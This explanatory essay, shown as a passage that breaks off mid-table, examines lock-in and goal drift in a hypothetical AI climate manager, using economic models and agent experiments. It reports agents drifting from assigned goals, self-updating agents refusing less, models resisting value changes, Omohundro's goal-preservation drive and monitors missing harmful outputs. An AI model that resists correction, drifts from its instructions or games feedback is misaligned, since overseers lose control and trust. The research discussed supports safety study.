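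Hanson also argues that living forever does not bring power. Bacteria were long thought to be immortal, yet they compete constantly. In his view, one power could impose its values everywhere only if a single AI suddenly outgrew all its rivals, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill partly answers this in a 2025 essay, arguing that growth in AI capabilities could accelerate so sharply that even a small lead would become decisive, and that strong defences could keep several powers in place without a takeover. Both replies depend on an explosion in AI-driven technology that may not come.

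A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, thought that the ability to redesign minds would speed up evolution, and that actors who fixed their values would lose to others who could still adapt. This is a good objection where rivals exist, as when companies sell competing products. It works less well for an AI that manages the Earth's climate, because the planet has only one average temperature and two managers can't each set their own. A bad manager might therefore never face a rival with better results.

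History provides little direct support for either side. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review of MacAskill's book, calls it contentious to claim that society is unusually easy to shape now and will later harden, like cooling glass. Nobody has seen a civilisation harden in this way. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but a roulette wheel has friction, and the two sides disagree about whether history has anything similar. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the very long run.

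Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI, raised a problem that error correction cannot solve. An AI might keep its stated goal perfectly and still accept a bad argument about what the goal requires. In his example, a civilisation devoted to producing pleasure accepts a flawed proof that a new method produces twice as much. For an AI manager, the goal might be to protect natural ecosystems, and the argument might be about whether genetically altered corals count as natural. A persuasive mistake could redirect the manager for centuries.

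Finnveden answered that an institution could forbid all its AI systems from doing anything that resembled ethics or philosophy, though he considered this a bad idea. Dai doubted that an institution could separate philosophy from technology so neatly, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only way to lock in some values wasted 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that lock-in was possible.

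Trammell worried that storing everything 25 times would leave only 4% of a civilisation's storage for new information, and that rivals with less redundancy might overtake it. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need such protection. He conceded that an institution that cared less about the distant future for its own sake might not provide it. An AI manager that discounts future welfare would likewise have less reason to preserve its own goals.

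### Lock-in that nobody decides on

Economists have long studied a weaker kind of lock-in that doesn't require anyone to intend to fix the future. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) analysed technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

A simple version of his model has two technologies, A and B. Half of all adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter gets a benefit of 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. At first, people choose their favourite. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra benefit from earlier adopters exceeds the 2 that people who prefer B would lose by switching, so everyone chooses A from then on.

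Random arrivals will eventually give one technology such a lead, typically after a few hundred adopters. Nobody can know in advance which one. The winner may also be worse in the long run, because an early run of people who happened to prefer A could make A win even if B would have improved faster with use.

Changing course gets harder with time. When A leads by 100 adopters, a subsidy must exceed 8 to persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B, and the threshold rises to 98 when A leads by 1,000. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to undo lock-in, and that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it early.

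Railways are a common example of lock-in. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, explains that a railway gains more from using a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. A different gauge might have been better for everyone, but no railway would benefit from switching alone.

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended this idea from single technologies to whole industrial economies. He argued that fossil-fuel technology and the institutions around it developed together and reinforced each other. A power company builds coal plants, universities train engineers to run them, and regulators write rules that suit them. A cleaner technology has to compete with this whole system as well as with the price of coal, so it can spread slowly even when it looks better on environmental and economic grounds.

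### How dependence on a cooling programme could grow

No source applies Arthur's or Unruh's work to an AI manager, but an aerosol programme seems to have the same features. Suppose governments start with sulphur in 2040 because it is the best-studied material. By 2080, factories, aircraft and safety rules all suit sulphur. The AI manager has learned from 40 years of measurements, none of which show how the planet would respond to calcium carbonate. Even if calcium carbonate were safer, switching would mean replacing a known system with an untested one.

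The manager could benefit in the same way. A rival system might have a better design, but it would have no record of managing the real atmosphere. People's skills would also fade. If an AI had set the dose every month for 40 years, few engineers would have made that decision themselves, and governments that wanted to take back control might have nobody with the experience to take over.

People outside the programme would adapt too. Farmers might plant crops that suit the cooled climate, and banks might lend against coastal property that only continued cooling protects. They would then lobby to keep the current target, whatever the original reason for choosing it.

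This kind of lock-in is weaker than one in which an AI defends its goals by force. It makes change slow and expensive but seldom impossible, so it may not meet Ord's stricter definition. Software can also be easier to replace than a power station. Governments could depend less on one system by using common data formats and testing a second controller on the same measurements. But they would have to pay for this from the start, when the first system was working well and a second looked like a waste of money.

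### When people and AI learn from each other

An AI manager could also lock in beliefs if people learned from it while it learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It proposes that the loop could eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

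In the paper's mathematical model, several people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each takes a new, imperfect measurement at every step. They report their current beliefs to one AI, which combines the reports and sends the result to everyone. Each person then combines it with their own measurements.

The mistake is double counting. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already reflects that person's earlier belief. The AI then learns from the updated beliefs as if they were independent, so it counts the same measurements again.

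The outcome depends on the product

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by the product. If the product is 0.5, the repeated counts add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2, so new measurements eventually outweigh them. If it is 1.1, a piece of evidence counts about 117 times as much after 50 trips, so early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them.

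Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that the chance of this is zero if the product is more than 1. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. The proof assumes that people and the AI never notice the double counting. The team also notes that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

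The team simulated this in ordinary language with 100 artificial people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. They took four opinions from an online debating forum, such as the claim that population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an AI authority read everyone's stated beliefs and broadcast a summary, and the artificial people revised their views according to how much they trusted it. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

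On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, the average started close to 0.5 and finished around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs. This shows the loop can produce agreement on an extreme view, but the simulated people were all copies of one model and received no new evidence. Real people vary more, and some would check the facts.

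The third test used WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The team removed conversations that looked automated and measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote, mainly on morality, politics and religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster after each switch to a model that OpenAI had trained on newer data.

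On morality, politics and religion, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The evidence on model updates was stronger, as the trend in variety turned downwards at all three that the team could study. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

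Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates. Less variety also falls far short of lock-in, since people who write about fewer topics may still be able to change their minds.

The loop would matter for an AI manager whose objective followed public opinion, though this is again inference. Suppose people learn about the climate mainly from the manager's reports, and the manager surveys them each year on how much warming they will accept. If an early report understates the harm from melting ice, people will accept more warming. The manager would then treat their answers as new evidence that the warming is acceptable and write its next report accordingly.

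With eight billion people, the product would exceed 1 even if both weights were only 0.00002. But the team points out that, in practice, trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so size alone does not prove that the loop would run away. The manager's designers could weaken the loop by giving people the raw measurements and by discounting opinions that the manager had helped to form. Those opinions would be hard to identify after a few generations, when nobody could remember a time without the manager's reports.

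### The case for locking some things in

Lock-in can also protect people. Many constitutions make basic rights harder to change than ordinary laws, so that a temporary majority cannot abolish them. MacAskill's essay suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have steered the very long-term future in this way. Their liberal values have lasted more than 250 years in recognisable form, and could last much longer if the United States led in AI and built institutions on those values.

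Refusing to lock anything in is also risky. If every principle stayed open to revision, a future dictator could remove protections for minorities and then prevent anyone from restoring them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Freedom of speech is a natural candidate, because later generations need it to argue that an earlier one was wrong.

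There is a similar case for permanently banning an AI manager from making any region uninhabitable to benefit another. A binding promise to keep removing carbon might also be worth having. Removal costs far more than renewing the cooling, so people would probably break a promise they could cancel at any time.

The case for permanence is weaker for detailed targets. Suppose people are 95% sure of each principle they want to make permanent, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that every principle is right is about 86% if they lock in three, but about 8% if they lock in 50. A rule that guarantees everyone enough clean water is also likely to stay appropriate for longer than a fixed temperature target.

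Even a short list can contain an error that nobody yet recognises. Many eighteenth-century defenders of liberty accepted slavery, and the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill warned that fixing today's best guesses forever could make unrecognised mistakes permanent.

In reply to the paradox, Hanson argues that a body strong enough to protect a few principles worldwide, and to stop countries from competing in ways that threaten those principles, would also be strong enough to impose other values. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger in his own proposals. An AI manager with permanent authority to protect everyone's environment would carry the same risk, since it would also control the temperature their harvests depend on.

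## How an AI manager's goals could drift

Value drift occurs when the goals an AI manager acts on change without a legitimate decision to change them. It is the opposite failure from lock-in, which keeps a goal in force after people have stopped wanting it. If governments vote to raise the temperature target from 1.5°C to 1.7°C, the manager's goal changes, but this is not drift because governments made the decision. The goal has drifted if the manager gradually comes to treat 1.7°C as close enough, even if 1.7°C is the better target.

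### Four routes to a different goal

One of the routes in the table is through an agent's context, the text a language model takes as input when it generates its next action. The context includes the agent's instructions and a record of what it has done so far.

| Route | How the goal changes | Invented example from a cooling programme |
|---|---|---|
| Continued learning | The manager updates itself from experience, and the updates alter what it pursues | It learns that officials like reassuring reports, and starts to choose doses that produce them |
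| Accumulated context | A long record of past decisions outweighs the original instructions | After decades of renewing the particles, it carries on when it should phase them out |
| Succession | A new system takes over with a slightly different goal | Engineers train it on the old manager's decisions, including the bad ones |
| Competition | Some goals help a system to win or keep its position | Governments keep choosing the cheapest manager, which is the one that puts off carbon removal |

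Copying errors are a much smaller danger than any of these. Keeping five copies of each bit would practically rule out errors for a thousand years, by the estimate in the previous section. *AGI and Lock-In* points out that error correction only ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It doesn't stop a program that runs exactly as designed from learning something that changes its goals.

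### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose the chance of a lasting change in the AI's goals is p each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that the original goals survive for T years is then (1−p)^T.

| Yearly chance of lasting change | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
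| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

For the manager's goals to have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the chance that they change in any given year must be about one in a million. Nobody could confirm such a low figure by watching the manager. After n years without a change, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million years without a change, or 3,000 years from each of a thousand copies.

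The formula can mislead in either direction because it assumes that the chance of drift is the same every year and doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. If the yearly chance started at 0.01% but doubled every century, as the world grew less like the one in which engineers tested the manager, the chance of going 1,000 years without drift would be about 0.003% instead of 90%.

The stability of the manager's design may also be uncertain. Suppose a manager is equally likely to be fragile, with a 0.1% chance of goal drift each year, or sturdy, with a one-in-a-million chance. Its goals have about a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the sturdy case. Putting the average yearly chance into the formula would give only 0.7%. For the same reason, Weitzman's effective discount rate falls over time when the true rate is uncertain.

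The formula does not capture slow change. A temperature target that rose by 0.001°C a year would not change noticeably in any one year, but it would be 1°C higher after a thousand years.

### Drift during a long task

Most of the direct evidence on goal drift comes from language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch.

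The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one greatly reduced the drift.

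In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then recognise when to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 quarters, by which point its record ran to more than 90,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents drifted more through inaction than through action, by keeping high-emission shares they should have sold. An AI manager with the same weakness might fail to start phasing out a cooling programme on the date set in its instructions.

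Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the agents' conversation history. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, the agents generally drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsensical replies. Agents therefore seem to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

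Newer models drift less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with later models from four developers and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, many continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed the assigned goal. Some others appeared to recognise that goal but did not fully act on it.

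The team also changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. This failure was closer to a small case of lock-in than to drift, because the change was authorised. The same tendency to continue a pattern may have caused it.

Values from a model's training can also lead it to depart from its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models each completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of its ten runs at first and in all ten by the ninth task. It rarely drifted when the rule put security first.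 Unlike the other two models, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy rather than towards it.

Some agents fail suddenly instead of drifting gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model breaks down in some runs and rarely recovers. The breakdowns do not clearly coincide with the context window filling up. The survey also links goal drift to compressing an agent's context to save space, which can silently erase parts of it.

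### Agents that learn from their own work

A self-updating agent carries changes into later tasks, whereas an agent with fixed software can drift only within a task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent write itself lessons from past work over three rounds. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the underlying model was the same. In a separate test, models that trained themselves for 200 steps became steadily less safe.

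The team also gave leading models records of past cases that showed which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions at the expense of the people they were meant to serve. One agent giving medical advice reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The team wrote the records by hand to encourage this behavior, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

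*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison between learning and fixed agents. It tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools against otherwise similar assistants that could not. The study searched for tasks on which only the self-updating agent failed. On the tasks selected this way, the self-updating agent behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests and the fixed agent in none. Across all the candidate tasks the search generated, the self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%).

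The self-updating agents also completed more of the 720 tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Many of the failures came from lessons that were useful in one setting and harmful in another, such as a shortcut that an agent turned into a rule for all future tasks. An AI manager would face the same trade-off. It must learn from a changing planet, but a lesson from a decade with no large volcanic eruption could be dangerous if one occurs in the next decade.

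### Successors and rivals

Over a thousand years, people would replace the manager's software many times. If each new system learned from the one before, small changes could build up. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes models that started out safe but became less safe as each version taught the next, with larger models declining more. This decline did not occur when the training used randomly chosen harmless prompts, so this kind of succession does not always erode a model's values.

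Competition can change which goals dominate even if no system changes its own goals. Suppose that 1% of the world's regional environmental managers put off carbon removal, and that the money they save makes their numbers grow 5% faster each decade than the rest. After 1,000 years, they would make up about 57% of all managers.

New technology can favour some values in a similar way. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that farming brought larger groups of people together and so favoured societies that accepted hierarchy. It predicts that such pressures will matter less once one institution dominates all others, but that would replace competition with a concentration of power.

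*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports experiments in which AI agents drifted after they repeatedly earned high rewards for breaking constraints. In groups, agents imitated each other's successful violations, so the violations spread quickly.

### From hours of operation to centuries

These experiments show that all four routes can plausibly operate in current AI systems, but they don't give a value for p, the chance of drift per step. The newer model barely drifted in its ten runs of 30 steps, or 300 steps in total. If the steps are treated as independent, the 3/n rule shows only that p is below about 1%. A manager that decided once a month would take 12,000 steps in a thousand years, and if p were 1%, its goal would almost certainly change within the first 50 years. But the experiment would look the same if p were thousands of times lower.

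The tests may also exaggerate the danger. The researchers applied pressure on purpose or searched for failures, and the stock-trading agents got their goals from a few lines of instructions. A planetary manager would presumably undergo far more testing, but it would also face situations that no short test includes, such as an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any in its training data.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

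A capable agent might resist drift without human help. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification, because an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals.

Suppose a manager's goal is to preserve ice. It expects to save 90 units if it keeps that goal, but only 40 if engineers make it care about harvests instead. The new version might produce excellent harvests, but the current version values only ice, so it prefers to keep its goal. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might gain by visibly adopting a goal that made blackmailing it pointless.

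There is some evidence that current systems protect their goals. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. But an agent can protect its goals only from changes it notices. The agents in the drift experiments seldom seemed to guard their assigned goals this way, and they may not have held those goals strongly enough for the argument to apply.

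A strong drive to preserve its current goals would reduce drift in an AI manager but make lock-in more likely. The manager would have the same reason to resist a legitimate vote to change its target as to resist a bad lesson from experience.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor

An agent that wants to preserve its goals also has to decide whether to trust the system that replaces it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward mathematical version runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

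Suppose a manager takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal logic, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same rule and logic. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

An AI manager cannot prove that everything its successor proves is true if the successor uses the same logic as the manager. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a sufficiently powerful system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The manager could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker logic, so the logic would weaken with each successor.

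In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected reward would keep their properties over time. This would help a real manager, which could prove hardly anything about the climate with certainty. But the risk of losing the goals would still compound with each succession. If people replaced the manager every 20 years, there would be 50 successions in a thousand years. A 99% chance of preserving the goals each time would leave about a 61% chance that they survived all 50, and a 99.9% chance each time would leave about 95%.

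### Values mixed with knowledge

These arguments are simplest if an agent keeps its goals separate from the rest of its knowledge. A controller with a written reward function comes close, because engineers could store the function in a protected file and let the rest of the system learn.

A more general AI might have no such file, because it might store its values across many habits and intuitions, as Finnveden and colleagues think people do.

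Even a goal in a protected file depends on concepts that can change. Suppose the goal is to hold warming at 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and scientists then find that the pre-industrial climate was 0.1°C cooler than they had thought. The manager could follow the words of its goal and lower the planet's temperature by 0.1°C, or it could leave the temperature alone and keep to the climate that the founders expected. Its designers would have to say in advance which choice counts as drift, and they could not foresee every such case.

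### Resets, votes and retesting

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AI systems might drift, and ask how an institution could stay stable anyway. One method is to restore an original copy of the AI system whenever a new or important decision comes up. The copy has had no chance to drift, and it needs to learn only what the decision requires. Systems that do routine work could often return to a well-tested state.

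A manager from 2030 that engineers restored in 2600 would have to learn centuries of science and politics before it could judge anything. How people briefed it could sway its judgement, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the case. Resets also discard useful experience. In *SEABench*, the fixed agents were safer than the self-updating ones but completed fewer tasks.

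Another method is to let many copies decide separately and follow the majority. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But voting doesn't reduce errors when the same misleading argument persuades every copy, however many there are. Most of the drift in the experiments with coding agents was in a consistent direction for each model, so a vote among copies would not have removed it.

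An institution could also use AI systems that have been exposed to fewer events to supervise and retest the experienced ones. The testers could simulate a crisis and see how the manager responds, or inspect its internal workings if researchers learn to interpret them well enough. Das and colleagues tried a simple form of supervision, in which a monitor read one model's written reasoning. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55% of the harmful outputs from agents that rewrote their own tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in a tool.

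Retesting detects drift better when each version is compared with a fixed standard. If each new version had to match only 98% of its predecessor's decisions, and each changed a different 2%, the fiftieth could disagree with the original on every decision. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the first version rather than the previous one.

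Tests still cannot reproduce every condition a system might face. *AGI and Lock-In* mentions that inputs which build up over a long time would take a lot of resources to simulate, and that a system might behave badly only when it recognised them. This gap in testing is serious for a planetary manager because its experience would consist largely of such inputs.

### When protection against drift becomes lock-in

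The remaining method is to keep the AI away from whatever might change its values. If some argument regularly made experienced copies disagree with the originals, the institution could train simple systems to recognise and block it. When a decision seemed to require the blocked argument, the institution would choose a safe but suboptimal option. A stricter institution could stop all philosophical inquiry that might affect its values, and the strictest could also halt technological and social change so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

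These measures would probably work, but they work by preventing thought. An institution cannot tell whether an argument is a manipulation or a real moral discovery without letting someone consider it. If it blocks both, it keeps its founders' mistakes along with their values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way. They also say an institution could use their methods to reduce changes from reflection and learning, though they hope many actors would want to be open to such changes.

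Restoring an earlier copy of the manager, or retesting it against the original, can also lock in its original values. A copy restored from 2030 would judge new ideas by its 2030 values, and a test against the original would flag any moral improvement as a fault.

Limiting a manager to familiar questions could also hide physical dangers. Around 1930, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A manager limited to questions its founders had considered in 1930 would have had no reason to investigate that risk.

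Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. An AI manager could not rely on this, because the planet would keep changing even if society stopped changing. Ice sheets would go on melting for thousands of years in response to past emissions, and a manager that refused to consider anything new would apply its original goal to a world its founders never had in mind.

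## Keeping long-term plans open to revision

To avoid both lock-in and drift, people need ways to change an AI manager's plans on purpose. Economists, engineers and lawmakers have worked on this problem much longer than AI researchers, often by keeping choices open until people know more.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by the French economist Claude Henry showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more cautious about irreversible projects.

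Suppose an AI manager is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam is worth +10 if the valley's species also live elsewhere and −8 if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Building now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. A survey would show whether the species live elsewhere, but the delay would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. The manager would then build only if they do, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 on average.

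Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. A planner who will learn the answer can make the best choice in each case, for an average value of 5 here before the cost of waiting. A planner who won't learn it has to make one choice for both cases, and the best single choice averages 1. Option value is the difference, 4, and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning from the net gain of preserving the valley for now, which is 3 in the example.

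The manager should build at once, without waiting for the survey, if the delay would lose more than 4 units of value. If the survey gave the right answer only two-thirds of the time, waiting would be no better than building now. Waiting is also pointless when no survey result could change the decision, for example if the dam were worth either +10 or +2.

### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting to act on climate change can itself do permanent damage. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the cuts prove unnecessary, which is a reason to wait, but greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so there is also reason to act early.

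Suppose cutting emissions costs 6, and there is an even chance that the climate is sensitive enough to make the cuts necessary. Waiting a decade would reveal whether it is. If so, people would pay the 6 then and also suffer permanent damage from the decade's emissions. On average, waiting therefore costs 3 plus half of that damage, while acting now costs 6. Waiting is better only if the damage is less than 6.

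In Pindyck's simplest model, uncertainty is a reason to wait. With a discount rate of 4% and damage estimates that vary by about 20% a year without a trend, his formula justifies acting only when the estimated damage reaches twice the level that would justify it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But damage in that model rises in proportion to pollution, so the model leaves out tipping elements. He also cites the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that faster learning is a reason to emit less at first if cutting emissions involves no unrecoverable costs. If it does involve them, faster learning could be a reason to emit either less or more at first.

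An instruction to "keep options open" doesn't settle whether an AI manager should cut carbon emissions early or wait. Waiting preserves the option not to spend the money, but it can lose the option of a cooler planet, which is much harder to recover. This favours early cuts when the possible damage is large.

### Learning about an unknown threshold

Option value also depends on being able to learn without causing the harm. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this is difficult. A manager extracts a resource whose reserves also rise and fall at random. If reserves drop to a certain level, the system changes irreversibly for the worse. The manager does not know that level, only how likely each possible value is.

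The paper shows that the manager needs to track both the current level of reserves and the lowest level so far. While reserves are above that low, the manager runs no immediate risk of crossing the threshold, but it also learns nothing new about where the threshold is.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and reserves have fallen to 60 without a collapse. The threshold must then be below 60. Letting reserves fall to 54 carries a 10% risk of collapse, since 6 of the 60 remaining values lie between 54 and 60. If there is no collapse, the manager can rule out those values too. Letting reserves recover to 80 would be safe, but the manager would learn nothing more about the threshold.

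In some cases the best policy is to let reserves grow and extract only the surplus above a limit. In others, it is to extract a large amount at once. A third case has no optimal policy. The manager would like to extract quickly but stop as soon as it crossed the threshold, because whatever remained after a collapse would be worth more in reserve than extracted. Since it does not know where to stop, it can only get close to the best possible result. It does so by extracting very fast and locating the threshold "as fast as possible", which gives it a financial reason to look for a tipping point.

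The model describes a resource with a known discount rate, not a climate, and assumes that the manager notices a collapse immediately. Décamps and colleagues cite other models in which the catastrophe comes some time after the threshold is crossed, and an ice sheet would behave more like those. An AI manager could then pass the threshold, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it was safe. The model also lets the manager learn only by risking a collapse. Real scientists can study past climates and run simulations without warming the planet further, so a manager should exhaust these safer sources first.

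### Short commitments and prepared alternatives

Engineers who build sea walls can't wait until they know how far the sea will rise. In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues described a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal. They then map the possible sequences, choose a first step that leaves several of them open, and monitor for signs that they should switch.

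The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK's Environment Agency published in 2012, protects London and the estuary from tidal floods without committing the government to one design for the whole century. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of flood defences, and reviews the plan regularly. The existing Thames Barrier stays in use while planners reserve land for a possible replacement. They expect to choose between upgrading and replacing it around 2040, so that the result is ready by about 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, both dates move earlier. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising some of London's river defences from 2065 to 2050.

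A trigger must leave enough time to respond. If a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build and the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, planners must decide while the sea is still 15 centimetres below the level at which the old barrier becomes inadequate. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, they must decide while it is still 30 centimetres below. For an ice sheet, a trigger based on melting would come too late, so an AI manager would need triggers based on the causes of melting, such as total emissions.

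For a cooling programme, governments could authorise aerosol injections for ten years at a time and prepare a phase-out in advance. The phase-out could be triggered if carbon removal fell behind schedule or the injections damaged the ozone layer. The manager's objective should still count effects beyond the ten years, or it would have an incentive to improve results within that period at the expense of later ones. The main weakness of this method is that somebody must pay for alternatives that may never be needed, and carry out the phase-out when it is triggered. An AI manager could do this more promptly than a parliament, but only if the trigger is part of its objective or outside its control.

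### Penalising irreversible side effects

AI researchers have tried to make caution about irreversible change part of the reward itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and deviation measures how far the world has moved from a baseline. One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline, but this gives every irreversible act the maximum score, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. The team's own measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent can now reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could have done so from the baseline, and averages the losses.

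Suppose a simple world has ten states. Paving a meadow makes one of them permanently unreachable and melting an ice sheet makes five unreachable, so the projects' relative reachability scores are 0.1 and 0.5. If each project earns a reward of 3 and β is 10, the penalties are 1 and 5, so the agent paves the meadow but does not melt the ice sheet. Under the older measure both projects score 1, so the agent would accept both or refuse both, whatever the value of β.

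The measure can also reflect how long a change takes to undo. If the agent multiplies reachability by 0.99 for each year it needs to restore a state, a state it can restore in two years has a reachability of 0.98, while one that takes 220 years, as in the earlier carbon removal example, has a reachability of only 0.11.

The team tested these ideas in small grid worlds and found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal. The table gives the results for relative reachability.

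| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Fault in the tests |
|---|---|---|
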